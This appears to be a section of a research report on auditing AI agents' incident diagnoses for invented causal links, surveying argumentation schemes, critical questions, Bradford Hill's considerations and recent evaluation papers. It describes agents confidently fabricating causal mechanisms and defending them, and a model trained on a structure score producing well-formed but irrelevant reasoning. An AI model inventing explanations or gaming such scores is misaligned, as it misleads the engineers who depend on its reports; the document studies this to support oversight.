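*WarrantScore* (Mori, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) cites the same result, giving the human figure as 45.5%, and uses warrant generation in a metric for scientific peer reviews. For each claim in a review that has evidence, a language model writes a warrant and a classifier accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again, for up to three rounds. Another model rates the resulting warrant from 1 to 4, and the metric divides the rating by 4.

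If no acceptable warrant is found, the claim gets the full score of 1, on the assumption that evidence offered for a claim does support it. A claim whose warrant is rated 2, or doubtful, gets only 0.5. The metric can therefore give a higher score to a link that the model failed to explain than to one it explained badly. An audit that used this rule would pass some of the links the auditor is looking for.

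There is also little evidence that rating warrants improves the metric. On 50 reviews, WarrantScore correlated at 0.82 with human ratings of how well the reviewers supported their claims, compared with 0.70 for an older metric that checks only whether evidence is present. But both metrics multiply their result by the length of the review, and length alone correlated at 0.77. When Mori and colleagues replaced the model's ratings with random numbers, the typical correlation was still 0.79.

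A better safeguard is to record where each part of the argument came from. Chang and Chang give every part one of five states:

- *Stated*: the part is in the original text.
- *Elicited*: the source supplied it when asked.
- *Reconstructed*: the evaluator supplied it.
- *Absent*: nobody could supply it.
- *Contradicted*: the source's own statements about it conflict.

Chang and Chang also define a "charity delta", the share of an argument's essential parts that the evaluator had to reconstruct, with more weight on parts that provide more of the support. Suppose the auditor counts a claim, data and a warrant for each of the two checkout links, weights all six parts equally, and reconstructs both warrants. The charity delta is then 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33, which seems low for a diagnosis in which every warrant came from the auditor. Their separate measure of warrant explicitness, the share of warrants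 that the source stated or supplied, shows the missing warrants more clearly because it is 0 ÷ 2, or 0.

Their procedure is still too lenient for this purpose, because it rejects a step only when the evaluator can't find a plausible warrant, and an invented link usually has one. An auditor who has to reconstruct a warrant should leave the link open until there is evidence for it. Auditors should also be careful with the "elicited" state, since an AI agent may agree that it relied on a rule simply because the auditor suggested it.

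Vink and colleagues' system has a similar safeguard. It records whether each part of an argument came from the source documents or was added later, and a model's proposed changes take effect only when a person accepts them. A person can still accept a plausible invention, but the record will show that it was an addition. Only four experts took part in the study of the system, too few to show how often the safeguard prevents charitable repair.

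### Sentence labels or a record with fields

The auditor also has to choose a form for the result. Two 2026 papers offer very different forms, and confusingly both call theirs TRACE.

Kim and Yang (2026), in *TRACE*, label sentences. They work on chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before it answers. A small classifier gives each sentence any of eight labels that fit. Six are Toulmin's parts, and the other two are for sentences in which the model checks its progress or judges its own reasoning. A formula then turns the labels into a score:

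> Score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence
>
> Transition coherence = ½ × [(good transitions − bad transitions) ÷ all transitions + 1]

State validity is the average, across sentences, of how closely each sentence's labels match an approved combination. A transition is a move from one sentence's labels to the next sentence's. Moving from data to a claim is good, and moving from one hedge to another is bad.

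Across seven models and 39 benchmarks, the average score correlated at 0.74 with the share of correct answers. This correlation is probably overstated, because Kim and Yang tried many lists of good and bad transitions and kept the ones that correlated best with accuracy. They also used the score as a reward to train a small model. Adding it to rewards for correctness and length raised the model's result on a school mathematics test from 77.9% to 84.7%. When they rewarded only the score and length, the model learned to write well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant.

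The score is poorly suited to finding invented links. Suppose an agent writes, "The deployment went out at 14:02. The pool was full. The deployment leaked connections." If the classifier labels these sentences data, data and claim, state validity is 1. One of the two transitions is good and neither is bad, so transition coherence is 0.75 and the total is 0.925. The score doesn't penalize the missing warrant, because the classifier can only label sentences that exist. If the agent had more honestly written that the deployment "may have leaked connections", state validity would have fallen to 0.83.

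In one of Kim and Yang's own cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly reasoned in a clear structure from a false premise, about how oxygen reacts in acid. It reached the wrong answer but still scored 0.86. Kim and Yang say that their method evaluates the structure of reasoning, not the facts. Even on structure, their classifier recognises warrants least well.

Chang and Chang's format is a structured record with fields for the claim, premises, warrants, evidence, objections, missing evidence and verdict. A record for a causal claim adds fields such as assumptions and alternative explanations. Corrections are added as new versions, so the original remains available. The format is especially useful for an audit because the warrant has its own field, so a reader can see when the agent gave no warrant.

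Their main worked example is an argument that schools should fund music lessons to raise mathematics scores, because pupils who take lessons score higher. They record three claims with separate verdicts. The claim that music pupils score higher can be accepted provisionally if the data support it. The claim that lessons *raise* scores stays undecided until there is better evidence, such as a randomised trial, because family wealth might explain both the lessons and the scores. The recommendation fails as stated because it depends on that causal claim. Like the deployment link in the checkout diagnosis, the causal claim connects two observed facts without evidence that one caused the other.

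Chang and Chang define the format and illustrate it with constructed examples, but they report no performance test and plan a benchmark for later work. They list results that would count against the design. For instance, their eight-stage procedure would be unjustified if a single model call could write equally good records at a similar cost. They also acknowledge that automatic checks on the fields test consistency, not truth, so a model that fabricates evidence could pass them all.

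I would still choose the record for this audit, although I base that choice on its design, not on results. However, a model may fill in required fields even when the explanation gives it nothing to put there, much as the models in Riddell and colleagues' study padded their answers to reach three hypotheses. The instructions therefore have to allow "absent" as an answer, and a person should compare a sample of the completed warrants with what the agent wrote.

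## Choosing the scheme and its critical questions

Once each link is written out as a small argument, the auditor can look for the argumentation scheme it fits and ask that scheme's critical questions. Five schemes cover most of the reasoning in a diagnosis: cause to effect, effect to cause, correlation to cause, sign, and abductive argument, which supports a hypothesis because it explains the facts better than its rivals.

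Some of these arguments assume a causal link, while others try to establish one. ICAR's *Cause*, a reference entry from a French research laboratory, gives the example of two people who agree that farmers are using more pesticide and that bees are disappearing, but disagree about whether the pesticide is responsible. An argument that addresses their disagreement must try to establish the causal link. An argument from a known cause to its effect, or from an effect back to its cause, assumes the link. An agent can therefore use an invented link in a diagnosis by treating it as a rule that is already known.

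### Arguments that assume a causal rule

Singh (2025), in *Social Computing and Decentralized AI*, a set of course slides, summarises Walton's scheme for argument from cause to effect:

- Premise: when A happens, B generally will or might happen.
- Premise: A has happened, or might happen.
- Conclusion: B will or might happen.

The scheme's critical questions are how strong the general rule is, whether the evidence for it is good enough, and whether anything else could prevent the effect. Hastings's older list, reproduced in *Causal Argument* (Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, 2017), also includes the question of whether the cause is sufficient to produce the effect. That question is useful in a diagnosis. For example, a leak of two connections can't exhaust a pool of a hundred, even if the rest of the explanation is coherent.

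People mostly use this scheme for predictions, so its question about what might prevent the effect fits a diagnosis badly. We already know that checkout slowed, so the question is unnecessary there, but it still applies to steps that no one observed. For instance, if the database closes idle connections automatically, a leak might never fill the pool.

Argument from effect to cause instead infers a cause from its effect. In Walton, Reed and Macagno's (2008) version, given in *Causal Argumentation Schemes*, the first premise is again that B will or might happen when A does. The second is that B has happened, and the conclusion is that A presumably happened. ICAR's *Effect-to-Cause, arg. from* gives the example of inferring that a patient has an infection because they have a fever. This is a deductive fallacy, since fevers have other causes. It can still be reasonable as a defeasible argument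 when A is the usual cause of B, and the obvious question is what else could have caused B.

One scheme reasons from cause to effect, and the other from effect to cause. *Classifying Argumentative Relations Using Logical Mechanisms and Argumentation Schemes* (Jo, Bang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of each. In the first, record revenue at Walmart supports the prediction that its share price will rise. In the second, an art gallery's loss of half its paintings in a month supports the claim that it is about to close. The deployment link in the checkout diagnosis is like the gallery argument, because the agent started from a full pool and worked back to a leak.

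### Arguments from correlation

Argument from correlation to cause is the only one of the five schemes that explicitly concludes that one thing causes another. Walton's 1996 version has a single premise, that A and B are positively correlated, and concludes that A causes B. *The argument from correlation to cause in science communication* (Demollin, 2021) lists four things a correlation can mean: A causes B, B causes A, something else causes both, or the two are unconnected.

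His main example of an invented link comes from journalism. Researchers tracked how often 62 people opened Facebook on their phones and found that frequent users tended to have less grey matter in a part of the brain involved in reward. The researchers wrote that they couldn't tell whether the smaller volume led to more use or resulted from it. A journalist at a news site then added causation to these real findings, reporting that Facebook addiction causes a loss of grey matter.

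Theorists have written this scheme in several ways:

- Groarke and Tindale put the safeguards into the premises. The arguer has to assert that the correlation isn't due to chance, that no common cause explains it, and that Y doesn't cause X.
- Demollin adds a premise that a causal relation is plausible, and attaches eight critical questions. Five concern the correlation and its rival explanations. The other three ask whether the premises are adequate as a whole, whether there are exceptions, and whether a missing premise spoils the inference.
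- The 2008 compendium has only three questions, which ask whether the correlation is real, whether it is more than a coincidence, and whether a third factor causes both. An auditor who used that list would have no prompt to check for reversed causation.

Whether a condition is a premise or a critical question affects who must raise it. If "no common cause explains this" is a premise, an agent that offers no evidence for it has given an incomplete argument, whereas if it is only a critical question, the argument stands until someone asks. A premise seems better for auditing AI agents, since an agent can produce diagnoses much faster than people can question them.

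A more basic difficulty with using this scheme on a diagnosis is that a correlation is a pattern across many cases, and one release followed by one full pool is a single case. Demollin says that researchers usually rule out chance by measuring repeatedly, which an engineer can do only by going back to earlier releases. Within one incident, two curves on a dashboard may rise together minute by minute, but many curves do so during an outage.

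An auditor searching for implied causal claims should also look for the word "linked". Demollin quotes the philosopher Trudy Govier, who points out that the word suggests causation without asserting it, which lets a writer avoid defending the causal claim.

### Arguments from signs

Bob's argument from bear tracks to a bear is an argument from sign. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* gives this scheme two premises, that A is true in this situation and that B is generally true when its sign A is true, and the conclusion that B is true here. Walton's questions are how strongly the sign correlates with what it indicates and whether some other event would better account for the sign. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition for systems that write critical questions, uses an adapted list that also includes whether the sign could be present without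 what it is supposed to indicate.

Diagnostic agents constantly rely on signs, because telemetry consists of signs. The error message "could not obtain a connection" is a sign of a full connection pool, but a network fault might produce the same message. The critical questions for argument from sign are therefore the right ones for checking whether the cause and the effect each occurred. They are less useful for checking whether one caused the other, since a sign can reliably indicate that the pool is full without indicating what filled it.

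### Arguments to the best explanation

A diagnosis as a whole is usually an abductive argument. The agent has a set of puzzling facts, considers what might explain them, and picks the best candidate. Walton (2001), in *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments*, proposed a scheme for this, partly in response to an earlier version by John and Susan Josephson:

| | The Josephsons (1994) | Walton (2001) |
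|---|---|---|
| Starting point | D is a collection of data. | F is a finding or a set of facts. |
| Explanation | H explains D. | E is a satisfactory explanation of F. |
| Comparison | No other hypothesis *can* explain D as well. | No alternative *given so far* is as satisfactory. |
| Conclusion | H is probably true. | E is plausible, as a hypothesis. |

An agent that considered only one explanation automatically satisfies Walton's comparison premise, because it gave no alternatives. The Josephsons' premise is much harder to establish, since it covers hypotheses nobody has thought of. Walton draws a weaker conclusion from his weaker premise, so an agent that checks its hypothesis against his standard and then reports it as probably true claims more than his scheme supports.

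Walton attaches four questions to the scheme:

1. How satisfactory is the explanation in itself, apart from the alternatives?
2. How much better is it than the alternatives so far?
3. How thorough has the investigation been?
4. Would it be better to keep investigating than to draw a conclusion now?

One of the Josephsons' examples shows what good answers look like. A driver called Tidmarsh pulls into a filling station because his fuel gauge reads nearly empty. He has considered whether the gauge is broken and has no reason to think so. He also remembers that he last filled the tank a long time ago, which fits a nearly empty tank better than a broken gauge. Many of the diagnoses discussed earlier had only an initial observation like the gauge reading, with no rival explanation or further evidence.

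These questions matter more for a diagnosis than those of the other schemes because they raise explanations the agent left out. The questions for the cause-to-effect scheme can all have good answers even when something else was the cause. For example, the well-supported rule that leaks fill pools doesn't show whether customers filled this one.

The first abductive question is the easiest for an invented story to satisfy. Walton counts an explanation as satisfactory when it gives the person who asked for it a better understanding of the facts. A fluent, detailed account of leaking connections will seem to do that whether or not anything leaked, and the listener must look beyond the text to tell real understanding from the impression of it. Chang and Chang list the "just-so story" and fixation on a single hypothesis as the typical failures of abductive reasoning.

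People probably accept such stories easily. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker describe a study by Oestermeier and Hesse (2000), which classified the causal arguments in collections of ordinary text. In 78.2% of them, the writer supported a causal claim by describing a mechanism, as in "His anger caused the accident. It affected his concentration." The next most common type made up 3.9%. These figures don't measure what convinces people, but if readers are used to accepting a described mechanism as support for a causal claim, a model trained on human writing will have learned to supply one.

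The second question is harder to satisfy, but it still depends on which rivals the agent mentions. An agent can make its preferred explanation look strong by comparing it with weak ones. The audit therefore relies heavily on the third question, about how thorough the search was. The Josephsons ask how confident one can be that *all* plausible explanations were considered, and an auditor can partly check this from the agent's record of queries.

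Reports that an agent "found no sign" of a rival cause need particular care. Walton calls this reasoning argument from ignorance, and in *Argumentation Schemes & Their Application in Argument Mining* he gives its main premise as: if A were true, we would know it. The critical questions are how deep the search went and how deep it needed to go. If an agent says there was no rush of customers but looked only at payment-service logs, that premise is false and the lack of evidence counts for very little.

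Walton's fourth question concerns consequences as well as evidence. The Josephsons similarly ask how harmful a mistake would be and how urgently a conclusion is needed. During an outage, an engineer might sensibly roll back a release on weak evidence that it caused the problem, because a rollback is quick and easy to undo. This is a reason to act on the diagnosis, but it shouldn't make anyone more confident that the diagnosis is true.

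### What each question can catch

None of the lists above asks directly whether the supposed cause came before its effect. Oestermeier and Hesse's study does include wrong time order as a common objection to causal claims, with the example that server problems can't have caused a crash if they began after it. The auditor should add that question. (Lu and colleagues' agents seldom neglected this check, but it is cheap.)

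| Question | Scheme | Fault it can expose | How an invented link could still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the general rule strong, and what is the evidence for it? | Cause to effect | Missing mechanism | The rule is sound, but its conditions weren't met this time. |
| Is the cause sufficient for the effect? | Cause to effect | Missing mechanism | The agent assumes a leak as large as the story needs. |
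| Could anything have prevented the effect? | Cause to effect | Missing mechanism | The effect did occur, so the agent says that nothing prevented it. |
| What else could have produced the effect? | Effect to cause | Untried rival | The agent names one unlikely rival and dismisses it. |
| Is there a real correlation, over enough cases? | Correlation to cause | Coincidence | Releases and full pools both cluster in working hours. |
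| Could a third factor cause both? | Correlation to cause | Common cause | The agent checks one candidate and stops. |
| Could B have caused A? | Correlation to cause | Reversed direction | The agent argues from the direction of the calls, although delays can travel the other way. |
| Is there a plausible mechanism? | Correlation to cause, in Chang and Chang's version | Missing mechanism | The mechanism is possible but didn't operate. |
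| Would the relation survive an intervention? | Correlation to cause, in Chang and Chang's version | Coincidence, common cause | The agent predicts the result instead of testing it. |
| Could the sign appear without what it indicates? | Sign | Untried rival | The sign is right about the full pool and silent about its cause. |
| How good is the explanation in itself? | Abductive | Missing mechanism | The story is detailed and coherent. |
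| How much better is it than its rivals? | Abductive | Untried rival | The agent chose weak rivals. |
| How thorough was the search? | Abductive | Untried rival | The agent made many queries, all about its favoured cause. |
| Should the investigation continue? | Abductive | Untried rival | The outage is urgent, so any answer looks good enough. |
| Did the cause come first? | Added by the auditor | Wrong time order | Many harmless events also came first. |

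In most of the ways to pass, the agent gives an answer that is true in general or true of the wrong part of the diagnosis. An auditor can guard against this by requiring each answer to address the specific incident and causal link being audited.

### From questions to causal tests

Some critical questions correspond to tests in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to determine what causes what. Chang and Chang make the connection for argument from correlation to cause. Their five questions ask whether the correlation is real, whether a third factor could produce both variables, whether the causation could run in reverse, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the relation would survive intervention. Three of these have a formal counterpart:

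- The question about a third factor is a test for confounding, which occurs when a common cause makes two things vary together.
- The question about reverse causation asks which way the arrow between two variables should point in a causal graph.
- The question about intervention is what statisticians call identification. It asks whether the available evidence, together with stated assumptions, is enough to determine what would happen if someone changed A on purpose.

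A constructed example shows how the test for confounding works. Suppose an engineer divides past working days into 160 one-hour periods and counts how often the orders pool filled:

| | Hours with a release | Hours without a release |
|---|---|---|
| Busy hours | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Quiet hours | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |
| All hours | 21 of 50 (42%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

Across all hours, the pool filled more than twice as often when there was a release. But within busy hours a release made no difference, and within quiet hours it made none either. Releases merely happened more often when the site was busy. To estimate the effect of a release on purpose, written *do*(release), the engineer weights each traffic level by how common it is overall. Busy hours are 60 of the 160, or 0.375:

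> P(full | *do*(release)) = 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.25

The same calculation for hours without a release also gives 0.25, so the estimated effect is zero. The critical question "could a third factor cause both?" would have prompted the engineer to look for something like traffic. The calculation then shows how much of the correlation traffic explains. The result is right only if traffic is the sole common cause and the engineer measured it properly.

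Chang and Chang summarise the relationship as "schemes screen, families adjudicate", where a family is a type of reasoning with its own standard, such as deduction or causal inference. The scheme supplies the question, and a formal test decides it if one exists. If none exists, which they say is the case for most schemes, the auditor has to weigh the answers as ordinary defeasible arguments.

Walton, Reed and Macagno take a compatible view. They think their defeasible account of causal argument works particularly well early in an investigation, when people are forming hypotheses from incomplete information, and that in science, later stages test and refine those hypotheses. An agent's first diagnosis belongs to the early stage, but engineers may receive it in the same confident prose as a tested result.

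Chang and Chang also describe a quick way to spot some overclaims before doing any statistics. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which separates claims about association (what occurs together), intervention (what would happen if someone acted) and counterfactuals (what would have happened otherwise). If the premises contain only words of association but the conclusion recommends an action, the argument is missing a premise about what that action would do, as in "Errors rose after the release, so roll it back."

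However, formal tests depend on a causal graph that someone has drawn. If the diagnosing agent draws it, the graph may include an invented link, and a calculation that takes the graph as given won't remove that link. The graph should come from a source other than the diagnosis, such as the code or the system's documentation.

The checkout diagnosis is also a claim about one afternoon. Even if releases raise the chance of a full pool in general, this release may not have caused the pool to fill. "The release caused the pool to fill" implies that the pool would probably not have filled without the release, which is a counterfactual claim. Chang and Chang note that such claims need a model of the individual case as well as the observed facts. Statistics from past releases can make the claim more or less likely, but they can't establish whether it is true.

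### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

Medicine had faced a similar problem decades earlier. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when an association between an exposure and a disease should count as evidence of causation, and proposed nine things to consider. They translate fairly easily to software:

| Consideration | What Hill looked for | What would correspond to it in the checkout case |
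|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large difference in risk between exposed and unexposed people | The pool fills far more often after payment releases than at other times. |
| Consistency | The same association in different places and studies | The new version also fills the pool on other sites that run it. |
| Specificity | An association limited to a particular exposure and disease | Only servers with the new version hold extra connections. |
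| Temporality | Exposure before disease | The pool starts to fill after the release. |
| Biological gradient | More disease with more exposure | Open connections rise as more servers receive the new version. |
| Plausibility | A believable biological mechanism | Programs can fail to return connections. |
| Coherence | No serious conflict with what is known about the disease | The pool fills at a rate that a leak could produce. |
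| Experiment | Less disease after people remove the exposure | The pool recovers after a rollback and fills again when the version returns. |
| Analogy | Similar effects from similar exposures | An earlier payment release leaked connections. |

Hill's list includes temporality and gradient, two useful checks that the argumentation schemes lack. The gradient check is hard to satisfy with an invented link because it predicts a detailed pattern in the data. Plausibility and analogy, by contrast, are easy for a language model to provide. Hill gave plausibility limited weight because what seems biologically plausible depends on the knowledge of the day.

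Hill meant his nine viewpoints to help people decide whether some other explanation of the facts was as likely as cause and effect, or more so. He didn't intend them as a checklist with a pass mark. He thought none of them could prove or disprove causation alone, and he didn't treat any as indispensable. Their purpose is close to that of Walton's second abductive question. The two approaches fit together well because Walton's questions cover rival explanations and the search, while Hill's viewpoints describe the kinds of evidence that could separate one explanation from another.

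Hill was writing about associations across large groups of people, though. Judging strength and consistency requires many cases, and a diagnosis often has only one. For a fault that has never occurred before, the auditor may have little evidence except timing, the gradient within the incident, and an experiment.

### When several schemes fit

A critic could object that the choice of scheme is arbitrary and that the audit's result depends on it. Hahn, Bluhm and Zenker, citing work by Hitchcock and Wagemans, report that a fever can be an effect of an infection or a symptom of one. The argument "she has a fever, therefore an infection" could then fall under either of two schemes with different questions. *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), a critique of his 1996 book, observes that Walton's scheme for signs looks like causal reasoning, yet he lists argument from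 cause to effect separately. Walton calls argument from sign "clearly abductive".

Theorists don't agree on how many schemes there are, either. Garssen reduces everyday argument to three basic types, while the 2008 compendium lists ninety-six, though Walton says that the count depends on how subtypes are classified. He also says that a scheme can be hard to identify when the arguer leaves parts of the argument unstated. Agents rarely state their warrants, so the schemes in their diagnoses will often be hard to identify.

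The objection would be serious if the auditor had to pick one scheme and use only its questions. An auditor who classed the deployment link as cause to effect would ask about the rule and interference but would not be prompted to look for rival explanations. One who classed it as abductive would ask about rival explanations but might not think of reversed causation. The two could reach different verdicts on the same diagnosis.

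If a link fits three schemes, it makes sense for the auditor to ask all three sets of questions and drop the duplicates rather than choose one scheme. Grouping the questions by the fault they expose, as in the table above, makes duplicates easier to spot, because questions about rivals from different schemes then appear together. The scheme's name is only a way to find questions and doesn't affect the verdict. The combined list is longer, and some of the extra questions will be pointless for a particular link.

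This also limits the damage when a person or a program misidentifies a scheme. By default, an auditor could ask the abductive questions about the whole diagnosis and the correlation questions about every link, and add the others where they fit.

### No list is complete

The second objection is that an invented link might fail in a way that no question covers. There is good reason to think this happens, since Godden and Walton hold in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions* that a good argument needs a good answer to each critical question, but that good answers to all of them don't guarantee a good argument.

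Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, provide some evidence of how much the standard lists miss. They filled in Walton's question templates for the arguments in 21 passages of political and radio debate, which gave 129 questions. Then they had two small language models write questions about the same passages, and kept only the relevant questions whose answers could make the argument less acceptable. That left 207 question-argument pairs, of which 52 (25%) matched a question from the templates.

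About 16% of the models' valid questions asked for a definition, compared with none of the templates'. Asking what a word means can be very useful in a diagnosis. For example, "exhausted" might mean that the pool reached its limit for a moment or that requests queued for two minutes, and only the second would explain a slow checkout. The templates were better at raising possible exceptions, which 18% of their questions asked about, compared with 3% of the models'. The models date from 2023 and the passages weren't diagnoses, so the percentages won't apply here, but the result suggests using a standard list together with questions written for the case.

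Even Demollin's longer list omits Berkson's paradox, in which a correlation appears only because of how someone selected the cases. He treats it as beyond the scope of his paper, but it could easily affect an incident archive. Suppose that bad releases and customer surges are unrelated, but either one can cause an outage, and engineers record only outages. In the archive, most outages without a bad release will involve a surge, so bad releases and surges will seem to exclude each other. An agent that learns from the archive might then rule out a surge as soon as it finds a bad release.

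Questioning can also go on forever, because any answer can prompt another question. The 2002 diagramming paper calls this the completeness problem. Walton replies that an evaluator can judge an argument firmly only when the discussion closes, and then only relative to everything said in it. This is reasonable for a trial, which has rules about when it ends, but auditors need to set their own rule in advance, such as stopping when the remaining questions couldn't change what the engineer does.

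The list of critical questions is incomplete, but so is the usual alternative, in which a reviewer reads the diagnosis and asks whatever comes to mind. A list at least ensures that someone asks about the direction of causation and common causes every time, and a team can add a question whenever the audit misses an invented causal link. The auditor should keep the list with the verdict so that later readers can see which questions the audit left out.

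### Questions for the checkout diagnosis

For the link from the deployment to the full pool, the schemes and the added questions give:

1. When did the pool begin to fill, and had the new version reached the servers by then?
2. How often has this pool filled without a release, and how often has a payment release gone out without filling it?
3. Could one event have led to both, such as a sale that brought in customers and for which the team also released a change?
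4. Could the pool's troubles have led to the release, for instance because engineers were trying to fix an earlier shortage?
5. Does the new version use the orders database, and which part of its code fails to return connections?
6. Could a leak of that kind fill the pool in the time available?
7. What else could have filled the pool, and which of those possibilities did the agent investigate?
8. Which reading would differ between a leak and a rush of customers?

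For the link from the full pool to the slow checkout:

1. What does "exhausted" mean here, and for how long was the pool in that state?
2. Did the pool fill before checkout slowed?
3. Did the slow checkout requests wait for a connection, and does the wait account for the delay?
4. Could slow checkout requests have filled the pool by holding their connections for longer?
5. Could something else, such as a slow disk on the database server, have both slowed checkout and filled the pool?
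6. Has the pool been full at other times without checkout slowing?
7. Which other services does checkout depend on, and did the agent look at them?

One more question applies to the diagnosis as a whole: should the engineer roll back the release now, or look further first?

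## What the agent's own answers are worth

The quickest way to answer these questions is to ask the agent that wrote the diagnosis. Suppose an engineer asks which part of the new payment code fails to return connections, and the agent replies that the refund handler opens a connection to the orders database and never closes it when the card processor times out. The reply is specific, fits the rest of the story, and explains why nobody caught the leak in testing. But the agent could have written it whether or not it had read any of the code.

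### Nine models defend their verdicts

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, put critical questions to nine models about their own arguments. The arguments concerned 200 moral dilemmas from MoralChoice, a benchmark of short scenarios, and the researchers used only dilemmas in which neither option is clearly better. They graded how well a model could defend its verdict, whatever the verdict was. The procedure has four phases:

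1. The model reads a dilemma and gives a verdict. The researchers keep the reasoning it wrote beforehand and the justification it gave to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, as judge model, picks the argumentation scheme that best fits each text and rewords the scheme's critical questions to suit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions, once for its reasoning and once for its justification.
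4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers separately.

The scoring follows Trudy Govier's account of a good argument, in which the premises are acceptable, bear on the conclusion, and together give enough reason to accept it. The judges marked each answer from 1 to 3 on these criteria and then marked the defence as a whole. A defence failed if it got the lowest mark on anything.

Nine models, 200 dilemmas, two texts and two judges would give 7,200 scored cells. GPT-5.4 encrypts its reasoning, which removed 400 cells, and refusals and formatting errors removed another 22. The remaining 6,778 cells cover 3,389 defences, each scored by both judges.

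| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Cells with a failure | Same scheme in reasoning and justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | Reasoning encrypted |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
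| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Of all cells, 18.2% contained a failure, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for 67.8% of those. Some of Llama's failures came from formatting, because it often ignored the tags that separate reasoning from answer. Failures of relevance, which a listener would notice most easily, stayed below 0.5% for every model. Most failures occurred because the reasons were too weak for the conclusion or the defence left a question unresolved.

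The weak defences were about as long as the strong ones, but they hedged more. Defences with low marks for grounds used words such as "might" or "perhaps" about 13 times per thousand words, compared with 9 in the rest. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their argument in only 2.1% of cells. More often, they narrowed a claim when someone questioned it, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one.

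That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to score a diagnosis the same way. An agent that says the release may have leaked connections, but that it never looked at the code, has told the engineer what they need to know. Yet it would probably score lower than an agent that confidently makes up a refund handler.

The argument scheme also differed between a model's reasoning and its justification in at least a fifth of dilemmas for each of the eight models with readable reasoning, and in 42% for Llama. The largest shift was towards argument from consequences, which rose from about 8% of the reasoning texts to 16% of the justifications. Some of these changes may be noise in the labelling, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned every label and the reasoning was often several times longer than the justification. If diagnosing agents do something similar, one might pick the release because it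 was the most recent change and then justify the choice with an argument about leaking code. Questions about leaks would then test an argument the agent hadn't used to make the choice, which is another reason to ask the critical questions for every scheme that fits.

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases, and people decided the other 352 cases. If each judge had flagged 18.2% of defences at random, they would still have agreed about 70% of the time, so the agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also judging its own defences, although GPT-5.4 judged that about the same share of them had failed overall.

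The study's main limitation for this report is that it contains no causal diagnoses. The judge first chose from thirteen schemes, which include none of the five that matter most for diagnosis. The dilemmas also have no right answers, so the results show that models can defend their positions, but not whether they defend correct positions better than incorrect ones.

### Why a good defence is weak evidence

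How much a good defence should raise an auditor's confidence depends on how often the agent could defend an invented link equally well. In terms of odds:

> Odds that the link is real after a good defence = odds before × (chance of a good defence if the link is real ÷ chance of a good defence if it is invented)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gives a good defence for 95% of its real links and 85% of its invented ones, and that the auditor starts at even odds that a link is real. A good defence multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12, which raises the probability that the link is real from 50% to 53%. A failed defence multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.33, which lowers the probability from 50% to 25%. With these numbers, the auditor learns much more from a failure than from a success.

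The two chances are likely to be close, for two reasons. Any model can compose answers to many critical questions from general knowledge about pools and releases. The agent also answers from the same beliefs that produced its diagnosis. If it misread which service was calling which, as many of Lu and colleagues' agents did, it will probably repeat the mistake consistently when asked about the direction of causation.

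Asking the agent is still useful because it may contradict itself or admit that it never checked something, and because a specific answer gives the auditor something to look up. For example, an engineer can find out in a few minutes whether the refund handler opens a connection and fails to close it, as the agent claimed. Until someone checks, the answer is just another claim, and the evidence has to come from the code, the system's records or an experiment.

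### Models that question themselves

Some researchers have models check their own reasoning with critical questions. In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) have a model plan its reasoning as premises and conclusions before it answers. The model then answers eight yes-or-no questions about the plan, based on the parts of Toulmin's model of argument, such as whether evidence or accepted facts support the premises and whether the logical connections are valid. If it answers yes to at least seven, it uses the plan to produce its answer. Otherwise, it plans again. After five failed rounds the threshold drops to five, and after ten the model uses its latest plan regardless.

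The researchers tested this with five models on 40 reasoning and mathematics questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10. Scores rose by about 5% on average, compared with both the models' ordinary answers and their answers when told to think step by step. The researchers also tested two of the models with a plan but no critical questions. Summed over the four comparisons, planning alone added 0.9 points and the critical questions added another 1.0, roughly half of the total gain.

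The pass rule is too generous for an audit. A diagnosis with an invented link might fail only the question about evidence and still pass with seven out of eight. None of the eight questions covers rival causes or reversed causation. Castagna and colleagues found that some faulty plans passed the check, especially with smaller models. They also saw no sign that the method produced answers the model would never otherwise give. It seems to help a model choose among answers it could already produce, so it is little help if the real cause is not among them.

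Musi and Palmieri checked GPT-4's explanations by hand in *The Fallacy of Explainable Generative AI*, a pilot study presented at a 2024 workshop. They asked GPT-4 to choose a job candidate or a loan applicant and justify the choice by analogy, cause and effect, or a counterfactual. They ran each of four prompts 30 times in both settings and annotated the 240 outputs for fallacies and for mismatches between the reasoning GPT-4 named and the reasoning it used.

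GPT-4 sometimes presented an analogy as a causal argument. In one case it announced causal reasoning and then cited an applicant's high credit score, on the ground that past borrowers with high scores had repaid on time. That is a comparison with other people, and it doesn't establish that anything about this applicant would cause repayment. (The applicant had no credit score in the prompt, which gave only his name.)

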